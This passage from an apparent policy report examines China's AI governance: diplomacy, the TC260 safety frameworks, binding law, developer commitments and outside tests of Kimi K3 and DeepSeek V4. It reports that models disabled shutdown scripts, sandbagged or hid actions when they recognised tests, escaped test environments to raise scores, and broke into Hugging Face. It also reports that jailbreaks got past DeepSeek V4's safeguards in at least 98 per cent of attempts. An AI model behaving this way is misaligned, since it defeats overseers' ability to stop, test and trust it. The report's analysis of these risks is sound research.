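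Xi announced other plans unilaterally. In addition to its $20 million contribution to APEC, China will set up a centre for Asia-Pacific studies in Shenzhen and cooperation institutions for digital technology and cross-border data. These plans need no American consent, and other members can choose whether to use the centre and institutions. China seems to get more done this way than by negotiating common texts, but it does so as a donor, without getting others to accept a rule.

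The Shenzhen meeting is therefore only modest evidence of Chinese leadership. As host, China kept AI on the agenda and obtained a text that every member could accept, which takes some skill when the two largest economies are in a technology dispute. But the text creates no new obligations and omits the ideas that most clearly distinguish China's position from the US position.

### Direct talks between the two governments

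The most useful agreement on frontier AI would probably be one between the United States and China. Their officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is narrow, and neither side has let the other verify it, but it remains their clearest joint commitment on AI.

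Direct talks in 2026 do not appear to have produced any published agreement that limits AI. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), an interview held on the sidelines of a UN conference in Geneva, still discussed the "prospects" for renewed government talks. In it, R. David Edelman, who had spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, spoke about concerns that both countries share, including AI-enabled cyber attacks and biological risks. Such unofficial meetings help experts agree on terms and identify possible measures, but they cannot commit either government.

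Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin had a chance to do more when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a joint declaration. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons. None mentions AI, although the last promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, where the 2024 commitment would have fitted well.

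The point on UN reform could even make China's AI diplomacy harder. The three leaders want the UN to conform to its "fundamental mission of international peace and security". China calls the UN the main channel for governing AI, but Washington could cite this phrase to argue that the UN should leave subjects such as AI to national governments. China may read the phrase more broadly, and frontier AI is arguably a matter of international security. Still, the wording China signed suits the American position at least as well as its own.

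### The case for an American veto

Even with every other government's support, China might not be able to set effective rules for frontier AI, because some of the worst risks can arise before a company sells anything. A developer's staff, or a thief who stole a model's weights, might use the model to carry out a cyber attack. The model might also escape the company's control during testing. Rules against these dangers have to apply inside the laboratory, and somebody must be able to demand records, send in inspectors, delay a release or stop a training run.

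The power to enforce rules on an AI company belongs mainly to the state where the company has its headquarters, staff and computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American. If the United States rejected a treaty requiring tests and inspections, foreign inspectors could not enter a building in California to carry them out. On this view, the United States has a veto over rules for frontier AI, even if it attends no meetings and proposes nothing.

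The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off its newest models worldwide shows how strong this power is. The order was clumsy, and safety rules would need more careful methods, but no other government could have had the same effect so quickly. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a warning from outside AI. It took effect in 2021 with dozens of members, none of which had nuclear weapons. The treaty may have strengthened the moral case against these weapons, but it has not removed any warheads.

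Others can influence American laboratories, although the argument is right about inspections. The European Union's AI Act is the best example. It covers general-purpose models on the European market wherever developers trained them. Developers of the most powerful models must test them for severe risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, or face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Because Europe is a large market, most of the leading American developers, though not Meta, signed the code of practice that explains how to comply.

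European power also has limits. A company can release a model late in Europe or not at all, and the EU has much less power over a model that the developer uses only internally. The US government can also press the EU to enforce its rules leniently. But the European case shows that the American veto is partial and that a big enough group of buyers can weaken it.

China is poorly placed to copy this method, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their services there, so Beijing cannot threaten to shut them out of its market. WAICO's other identified members together produce only about 8 per cent of world output, and some of them, such as Russia and Iran, are also off limits to American AI companies. To influence American laboratories through market access, China needs the support of the EU, Japan or India.

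China also has a veto. Its best open-weight models are some months behind the American frontier, so strict American rules would only delay a dangerous capability if Chinese developers later released it for anyone to download. Each government can tell its own companies that restraint is pointless while the other country's companies carry on, which is the kind of deadlock Kindleberger feared. The American veto is stronger for now because new capabilities usually appear in the United States first, but lasting rules for the frontier would still need both governments.

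### Rules that do not need American consent

Most AI governance takes place outside frontier laboratories. Without US approval, a health ministry can require a human doctor to check an AI diagnosis, a court can refuse evidence from an unreliable face-recognition system, and a school authority can insist that pupils' data stay in the country. If many governments write the same requirements into law or public contracts, suppliers have a reason to meet them everywhere, because making one version of a product is cheaper than making twenty. The EU's data protection law spread after 2018 partly for this reason and partly because other countries copied it.

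China has real advantages. It is active in standards bodies and trains officials, and WAICO could help its members coordinate what they buy. China's open-weight models also give buyers more bargaining power. A ministry that finds an American supplier's terms unacceptable can credibly threaten to run Kimi K3 or Qwen instead. This would help the ministry enforce its own rules, whether or not China had written them.

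The United States can still use trade pressure against countries that adopt such rules. In June 2025 Canada abandoned a digital services tax, which would have fallen mainly on large American companies, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A smaller country that depends on the American market would find such pressure even harder to resist. But Washington cannot fight every public contract and technical standard in the world, and most matter too little to justify a trade dispute.

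Rules on use can prevent many everyday harms but do much less about frontier risk, because a hospital's purchasing conditions do not show how a new model behaved during testing in another country. China could therefore lead on use, standards and procurement despite American opposition, or at least American indifference. Beijing can restrain only its own frontier developers without Washington's consent.

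## Frontier risk in Chinese official policy

China can regulate its own AI developers without American consent, so its domestic policy is a fair test of how seriously it takes frontier risk. Chinese officials now write about severe risks in some detail, including models that disable the scripts meant to shut them down. But almost all of this is guidance, while China's binding rules on AI mainly cover content, data and labelling.

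### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In English-language AI policy, safety usually concerns accidents and unintended system behavior, while security concerns hackers, spies and threats to the state. A Chinese official can use *anquan* to cover all of these, so a translator has to choose between the two English words.

In the official English text of his speech at WAIC on 17 July 2026, Xi asked how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions. Sinocism's translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), uses "safety" instead. Another newsletter, ChinAI, uses both words in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, its translation of a state think tank's report.

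The ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, matters most in lists of risks. TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity, has published a guide to AI risks every year since 2024. The first, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), lists AI that tries to seize control from humans, threats to "ideological security" and foreign export restrictions on chips. All of these count as *anquan* risks, so a document can mention *anquan* often and still be mostly about censorship or supply chains. More reliable signs that a document addresses frontier risk are a named harm, such as a biological attack, and someone required to prevent it.

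"Loss of control" (*shikong*) is also ambiguous. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. In ordinary Chinese it can mean that a machine stops working as people want, or that people lose the ability to direct it. TC260 now uses the term both for a single malfunctioning warehouse robot and for AI that escapes human control altogether.

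### Framework 2.0 and what it added

TC260 released the second version of its framework on 15 September 2025, together with China's computer emergency response centre. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator, guided the work, and Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer (2025) say the second version mainly adds more on open models, jobs and catastrophic risks.

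*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that TC260 warned that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control. The 2024 version of its framework already contained nearly the same warning. The more important change in 2025 was that TC260 made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. It proposed that humans keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers build in "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Such a switch would help with a system that runs in one company's data centre, but would do nothing about thousands of downloaded copies.

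TC260 also explained more fully how AI could help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Models learn some of the underlying science from their broad training data, and many can also look up documents while they answer. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably includes knowledge with military uses. The main remedy dates from 2024, when TC260 told developers to leave sensitive data on such weapons out of training. This is only a partial answer, since a model with a search tool can find material that was not in its training data.

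The framework covered cyber attacks from the start. The 2024 version described how AI can find vulnerabilities, crack passwords and write malicious code, which lowers the skill an attacker needs.

According to Sheehan and Singer, the first authoritative official discussion of the risks of open-weight models came in 2025. TC260 pointed out that a flaw in a popular base model passes into every product built on it, and that criminals can retrain an open model for their own purposes. The only remedy it proposed was to assess more thoroughly how such flaws spread. This does not address criminal use, and it is a weak response for a country whose companies publish most of the world's best open-weight models.

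The framework also sorts AI risks into five grades, from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. If regulators attached duties to the top grades, the most capable models could face stricter duties.

### Framework 3.0

On 14 September 2026, TC260 replaced this version with its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports. The new version is much closer to current research on frontier risk. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that the speed and direction of progress might exceed what humans can predict or control.

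TC260 describes three kinds of reported behaviour in which models depart from expectations. Some models, when told to stop, changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Others broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores, which closely matches what OpenAI's agents did to the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges people's ability to interrupt a model and to trust safety tests. A year earlier, it had recommended one-click control without mentioning that a model might disable it.

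The new version also treats cyber attacks more seriously. It warns that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) might attack a network to achieve a legitimate goal, without a human asking it to. It says that users can remove the safety mechanisms from open models and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit them.

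The main practical idea in version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework is to combine tests by companies, verification by third parties and spot checks by regulators, as Li Yangchun, an official researcher, explained in CCTV News's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, admitted that China urgently needs more regular, professional testing of safety guardrails, and for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components. Spot checks will achieve little until China has that capacity.

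TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority", as it did in 2024. On catastrophic risk, it wants to "actively study" common guidelines but has not yet set any.

### What a Chinese developer must do by law

The framework is not legally binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), described it as a ruler that regulators can measure companies against. This gives it more influence than a voluntary document would have elsewhere, since few Chinese companies want to displease the Cyberspace Administration. A fuller version of the interview, published under the same title on the news site 华侨网 (2026), also mentions "red lines" for downloading and using open-source models. But crossing a red line in a guide is not an offence, and users outside China can ignore it.

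| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI, August 2023 | Binding | Content, data and security assessments for services open to the Chinese public |
| Labelling rules, September 2025 | Binding | Marks on AI-generated content |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | Binding | State support for AI and for monitoring its risks |
| Emergency-response guidelines, September 2025 | Guidance | How providers of generative AI should handle incidents |
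| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Nearly all AI risks, including loss of control |
| Changes to the export catalogue, October 2026 | Draft, though companies must already register exports | Licences for exporting the largest and most capable models |

The revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI for the first time, but it creates no new duties for developers. It directs the state to support research, data and computing power, and to improve ethical rules and risk assessment. The 2023 measures impose duties only on services for the public in China. They exempt models that a company uses only in its own laboratory, where some of the worst dangers could first appear.

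The export draft comes closest to a 2026 rule on frontier models, since it identifies them by size, training and rank. But it covers only what leaves China, so a model with dangerous hacking capabilities could need a licence for a customer in Jakarta but not for one in Shanghai. The draft therefore seems better suited to protecting Chinese technology than to preventing disasters.

In 2024 TC260 recommended registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning power passed a certain threshold. Two years later, China does not appear to have set up such a register. Legal experts have drafted AI laws, but the legislature has not adopted one. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, covered the drafts in October 2026. As of early December 2026, no Chinese law seems to require a developer to test a model for biological misuse, cyber misuse or loss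 of control before using or releasing it.

Emergency planning has moved a little further. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI among the risks for officials to monitor, and guidelines from September 2025 cover incidents at AI service providers. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes setting the threshold for a catastrophe at billions of dollars of damage, which is consistent with both the top tier of China's natural-disaster relief plan and a California law on frontier AI. However, officials use disaster tiers to decide how to respond to damage, and for a model that could help make a pathogen, the important decision comes before release.

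In China, guidance often becomes law quickly. TC260 drafted a plan of AI safety standards four months after the first framework, which led to some of the standards on labelling. Ten days after publishing version 2.0 of the framework, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer therefore expected China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States would do the same with its own voluntary guide. They were right about labelling, but the parts of the framework on severe risk have not yet become binding standards.

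### Xi's speech and what China asks of others

Xi devoted one of the four main points in his July speech to risk. He asked all countries to establish laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control". Near the end he also called for constant improvement of measures "to forestall loss of control". China's 2023 Initiative included a promise of human control that was missing from the 2025 Action Plan, so its return in a speech by Xi himself is somewhat significant.

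Xi did not say who should do the monitoring or what would trigger a warning. In the same passage, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American restrictions. His offers to developing countries included no help with testing powerful models.

At home, TC260 soon copied the speech's formula of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response almost word for word into its September framework, whose preface briefly mentions the search for answers to four questions Xi had raised about AI. The framework also names WAICO as a platform for international cooperation on AI safety. WAICO's founding agreement promises "safe" AI, but none of the three lines of work China has announced for it concerns severe risks.

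Chinese diplomats have raised these risks at the UN for years. In 2023 China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In September 2025 Ma Zhaoxu of the Foreign Ministry told the Council that AI should stay under human control at all times. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that he also urged major powers to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons and to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI.

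China has said less about frontier risk to the governments most likely to follow it. Nine members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation issued a declaration on AI in Tianjin on 1 September 2025, and the same nine have since signed the WAICO agreement. The declaration, translated in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, supports shared infrastructure, training, investment and "safe and responsible AI". It does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. Of the nine governments, only China's has a frontier developer to protect, so Beijing could probably have obtained stronger language easily had it wanted to.

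China's arms control white paper was also narrow. It discussed combining AI with chemicals with both civilian and military uses, but left out other weapons of mass destruction and cyber misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The agenda with Washington may be more specific. The Wire China cites American media reports that the topics for the leaders' 2026 summit in Beijing included unexpected AI behaviour and misuse of open-source tools.

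Frontier risk appears in Chinese diplomacy, but mostly in general appeals. The detailed lists of dangers and remedies are in documents that Sheehan and Singer judge to be mainly for Chinese regulators and companies. They note that TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, while China used the UN meetings the following week to promote the spread of AI through the economy. TC260 also publishes its frameworks in English, which is some evidence that they are also meant for foreign readers, but it has not asked any other government to adopt them.

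### The safety association and the AI summits

China has taken part in the series of international AI summits since the first, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui spoke in the opening session there. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* reports that he called for better management of technological risks, human control of AI and a stronger voice for developing countries. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration.

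At the Seoul summit in May 2024, China attended the ministers' session but did not sign their statement, in which 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work towards thresholds for severe risks. This was the most specific text on frontier risk from any of the summits. China sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, to Paris in February 2025. His delegation kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*. China signed the declarations in Paris and New Delhi, which dealt much less with severe risks. Its record suggests that it is more willing to join broad statements about safety than precise ones, although in Seoul it may also have objected to a text that American allies had largely written.

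The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched publicly on the sidelines of the Paris summit, is China's counterpart to the government institutes that Britain and the United States founded to study and test advanced AI. By late 2024, several such institutes had formed an international network without China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes the association as a bid to be included in international discussions. Its Chinese name is closer to "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development first. "Network" is also more accurate, because the association links existing universities and laboratories and does not have the staff or powers of a government agency.

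The association's leaders include the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao, the governance scholar Xue Lan and the AI researcher Zeng Yi, all of whom have warned publicly about superhuman AI. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call its creation a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI, though they expect substantial domestic obstacles. The association met foreign counterparts at the July 2025 conference in Shanghai, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which also doubts that the association can easily turn its expertise into influence.

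These contacts are useful because experts who already know each other can talk more quickly in an emergency. Britain has gone further and opened a formal government dialogue with China on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that China's ambassador in London publicly supported risk testing a few days before it opened. But the association does not appear to have joined the international network or published a joint test of a frontier model with a foreign institute. It also cannot order a Chinese company to open its models for inspection.

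### How serious is the concern?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that wants governments to agree to halt the development of superintelligence. It reads Chinese statements as a consistent sign that Beijing is willing to cooperate. Besides Xi's speech and the UN remarks, it quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries could end in an obvious disaster that everybody had ignored. MIRI has a reason to look for willing partners, and many of its quotations come from scholars with no power over policy. Beijing can also make public appeals to foreigners without committing itself to anything.

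Some of the better evidence for real concern comes from inside China. The computer scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on AI in April 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that three months later he warned publicly that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself. China's leaders take advice from at least one person who worries about this, though his briefing may not have covered it. TC260 then included the same danger in the preface to its 2026 framework.

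Chatham House is more sceptical about what Chinese leaders mean, arguing that "human control" in China effectively means control by Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. Matt Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) found that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to technological progress and competition between states. A year later, he and Singer concluded that China still gave development more weight than risk, in both rhetoric and practice. A state-affiliated think tank independently reached a similar ranking, accepting that very advanced AI might escape control but giving the problem medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely soon.

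These views are partly compatible. As Sheehan and Singer point out, a party that wants to control everything important has good reason to fear a machine that nobody controls. The sceptics are right about China's priorities so far, because its demands on content are binding while its warnings about catastrophe are only advisory. But those warnings have become more specific each year, and a regulator that regarded the subject only as diplomacy would be unlikely to describe shutdown resistance so carefully. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* was probably right that Beijing had opened AI safety to discussion without settling its own position.

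To show serious concern about frontier risk, China would have to sacrifice other interests rather than give more speeches. For example, a regulator could delay a profitable model because it failed a biological or cyber test. A legal duty to test models before companies use them internally would be even more convincing, since the public doesn't see what those models produce and they therefore pose little political danger to the Party. If regulators continue to punish companies only for forbidden content and misuse of data, the case for doubting China's concern will look stronger.

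The standard for grading risks will provide an earlier clue. If its final version requires tests for the two highest grades, TC260's warnings will have become rules for Chinese developers. Abroad, China could propose that WAICO's members report serious AI incidents to one another. Most members have no frontier developers, so China would have the most to disclose.

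## Frontier risk in the practice of Chinese AI developers

No Chinese law requires developers to test their models for severe risks, so safety depends on voluntary commitments and each company's own choices. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed AI safety commitments. Some Chinese developers now take more care over what they release, but outsiders still have few ways to check whether the signatories have kept their commitments.

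### The commitments of December 2024

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, part of a think tank under the industry ministry called the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), published the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. According to the AGORA database of AI policies, the signatories promised to set up safety teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and do safety research. AI Frontiers finds the text close to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers from several countries made around the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered the Chinese companies' promises important because few of these companies had joined the Seoul commitments.

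In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below them. AGORA's summary of the Chinese commitments does not include this promise. The Seoul signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would carry it out. Three Chinese companies signed: MiniMax, Zhipu (Z.ai) and 01.AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three had published a framework by late 2025. Five of the 17 signatories from other countries had also broken their promise to publish one.

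In July 2025 DeepSeek and other large companies described how they had carried out the December commitments, but no independent body is known to have verified their accounts. CAICT has some of the expertise to do so, and in February 2026 it added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an assessment that companies are invited to register for, so a developer that expects a bad result can presumably stay away. There is reason to expect some bad results, since Concordia AI reports that most of the coding models tested by a state-affiliated think tank lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse.

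People inside the industry also see the gap. Staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which calls for a shared way to check, compare and track safety commitments. It also says developers should test for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The contributors were not speaking for their companies, so the report does not commit any of the companies to either measure.

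### What companies disclose

Concordia AI reportedly found in 2025 that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers published safety evaluations. The count does not indicate whether those evaluations were any good, and it predates all the models released in 2026.

The closest comparison with American developers is the *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI. It covered five American and three Chinese companies. Four of the American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) had shared information about how they assessed severe risks, but only one of the Chinese companies, Z.ai, had done so. The reviewers were not satisfied with any of these assessments, because the tests covered too few risks and the outside reviews were far from independent.

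The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the best overall grade and ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment. It gave failing grades to xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France), with Mistral last. The best American companies are therefore ahead of the Chinese ones, but a company's nationality is a poor predictor of its safety.

Concordia AI's tests support this. Its monitoring platform gives each model a risk index for cyber attacks, biological and chemical misuse, and loss of control. An early summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, found that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk in every area, while the risk indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose sharply before falling back. A result so favourable to American companies is more believable because Concordia AI is based in Beijing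 and works with Chinese developers. By May 2026 it was reporting better safeguards against misuse but no progress on loss of control. In August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold.

### The Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, worked with Concordia AI on China's most developed scheme for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. They published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. The laboratory's tests cover seven areas:

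- cyber attacks
- biological and chemical harm
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming by the model
- AI research and development that escapes human control
- self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines
- collusion between AI agents

The framework sets red lines for outcomes that nobody should accept and yellow lines as early warnings that a model needs stronger protection. Testers consider what the model can do, who or what might cause harm with it, and where people will use it. The same hacking skill is therefore less worrying in a service that the developer monitors than in a model that anyone can run unobserved.

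In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai adapted the scheme for models that anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that thresholds for these models should be lower because the developer loses control of them after release. The table compares the two versions.

| Zone | Model in general | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with routine safeguards and monitoring | Publish the weights, provided that modified copies would also be acceptably safe |
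| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment | Release in stages, or only to approved users |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both | Suspend the release; if the weights are already public, rely on other defences |

The laboratory's first results, in July 2025, placed every model in the green or yellow zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated five of the seven areas in February 2026 but included no new biological or chemical tests. It covered 13 models, eight of them Chinese but none from DeepSeek.

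In the cyber exercises, the models quickly solved easy and medium tasks but failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from a mistake. The deception tests were more disturbing, because models became dishonest on unrelated subjects too when flawed examples made up as little as 1 to 5 per cent of the training data. Liu and colleagues also studied agents that pick up bad habits as they build their own tools and memories, and found that telling them to act safely gave only superficial protection. Persuasion was easier to deal with, since extra training reduced the shift in a model's opinions by up to 62 per cent.

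Shanghai AI Laboratory's research is serious, and it names Chinese companies' models alongside American ones. But the laboratory is not a regulator, so a developer could still release a model that crossed a red line.

### Outside tests of Kimi K3

The most detailed public evidence about the risks of Moonshot's Kimi K3 comes from outside the company. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested the model's hacking ability. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the launch and shortly before Moonshot released the weights.

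One test measured how close models came to a working attack on each of 41 real vulnerabilities in part of the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such work. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the leading models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A complete attack took 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert. On average K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models between steps 28 and 29. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders and was designed so that an attack could succeed, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended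 networks once somebody had given it a way in. Even so, K3 had completed the kind of long task that the models in Liu and colleagues' study had failed six months earlier.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The evaluators had switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure the models' full ability, so the test does not show how well those safeguards would have worked. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's lower scores may be due to distillation, training a model on another model's answers. If so, the lower scores are not evidence of caution at Moonshot.

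Private evaluators have also tested Kimi K3. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found strong performance on short, well-defined technical tasks. A small audit by Anzen Research in August found that K3 almost always recognised when it was being tested, and that its measured misbehaviour varied several-fold with its settings. This is weaker evidence than the government test, but it is a reason not to rely on a single reassuring score.

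There is much less evidence on biology. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten people used K3 and ten used a rival model, Beam, to reconstruct a protocol on paper. The K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but eight of the ten K3 users scored zero, and one person earned about 85 per cent of the group's points. With so few people and no laboratory work, the trial cannot establish how dangerous K3 is. The uneven scores also illustrate how an average can mislead, since one capable user could be enough to cause harm.

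### DeepSeek V4 and the interests of an American evaluator

DeepSeek has sometimes opened its work to outside scrutiny, as when it put its earlier R1 model through peer review at the journal Nature, which Tse and colleagues cite as good practice. The official American evaluation of its 2026 model, V4 Pro, measured ability and cost but not safeguards. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in five fields and estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. On a set of difficult hacking exercises, V4 scored 32 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent.

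In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported that even attackers with little skill got past V4's safeguards in at least 98 per cent of attempts in every area tested, including chemical, biological and cyber threats.

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which promotes American technology and restricts chip sales to China, so it has an interest in finding Chinese models inferior or unsafe. It announced an earlier evaluation under the NIST headline *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some of its tests of DeepSeek's V4 are also harder to check because they are not public. But CAISI chose its V4 benchmarks before seeing the results, reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores, and reported that V4 cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

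The K3 results are easier to trust because a British institute shared the work. They also served American interests less than it might seem, since a Chinese model that is worse at hacking is also less of a threat. China could address any remaining suspicion by having its own institutes repeat the tests and publish the results, including those for American models.

### Safeguards that users can remove

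Developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Tse and colleagues add that a little further training can often remove a model's refusals, and that customers sometimes weaken them by accident when they adapt a model for harmless work. The largest models are expensive to modify, but one well-funded group could do it and publish the altered copy. Developers should therefore judge an open-weight model by the worst a capable user could do with it.

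American security analysts see this as a danger to their country. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight models. Beijing has evidently been less worried. Webster infers that it did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 an unacceptable risk.

Supporters of open weights reply that secrecy has dangers too. Outsiders can examine a downloaded model in ways its developer cannot block, as Irregular did when it ran K3 on its own machines. Open models can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). A hospital or small government could do the same without sending details of its weaknesses to a foreign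 company.

These benefits are real, but the argument that open release helps defenders is stronger for hacking than for biology. Defenders may be able to fix software within hours of finding a flaw, while a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute. Open release therefore seems reasonable for most models but hard to justify for one that could substantially help someone make a pathogen.

Two Chinese companies have tried to reduce the risk before release. Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a more capable successor to K3. Moonshot's approach is promising because users cannot easily restore knowledge that a model never acquired, although they can supply some of it themselves. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability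 in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal cyber test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the precautions.

The filtered model was still better at hacking than its predecessor, so the precautions slowed the growth of this ability but did not stop it. Moonshot's stated aim is to avoid releasing weights that would push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit moves with the frontier, so whenever an American company builds a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot can publish a more dangerous one and still meet its aim. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for models well behind the frontier, though they warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. A fixed limit on what a downloadable model may do would be safer.

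Another weakness of their framework is that it leaves out loss of control, on the ground that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Such evidence may be slow to appear, and the difficulty of switching off every downloaded copy seems reason enough to include the risk.

### Could China propose limits that its own companies do not meet?

Governments sometimes propose rules that their companies do not yet follow, then use an international agreement to make those companies comply. China could do this credibly if it set a date by which its own developers had to comply. Without such a date, critics could reply to a Chinese proposal for strict testing that DeepSeek had failed the 2026 safety index. China would find it even harder to propose red lines, because no Chinese developer is known to have cancelled a model for crossing one.

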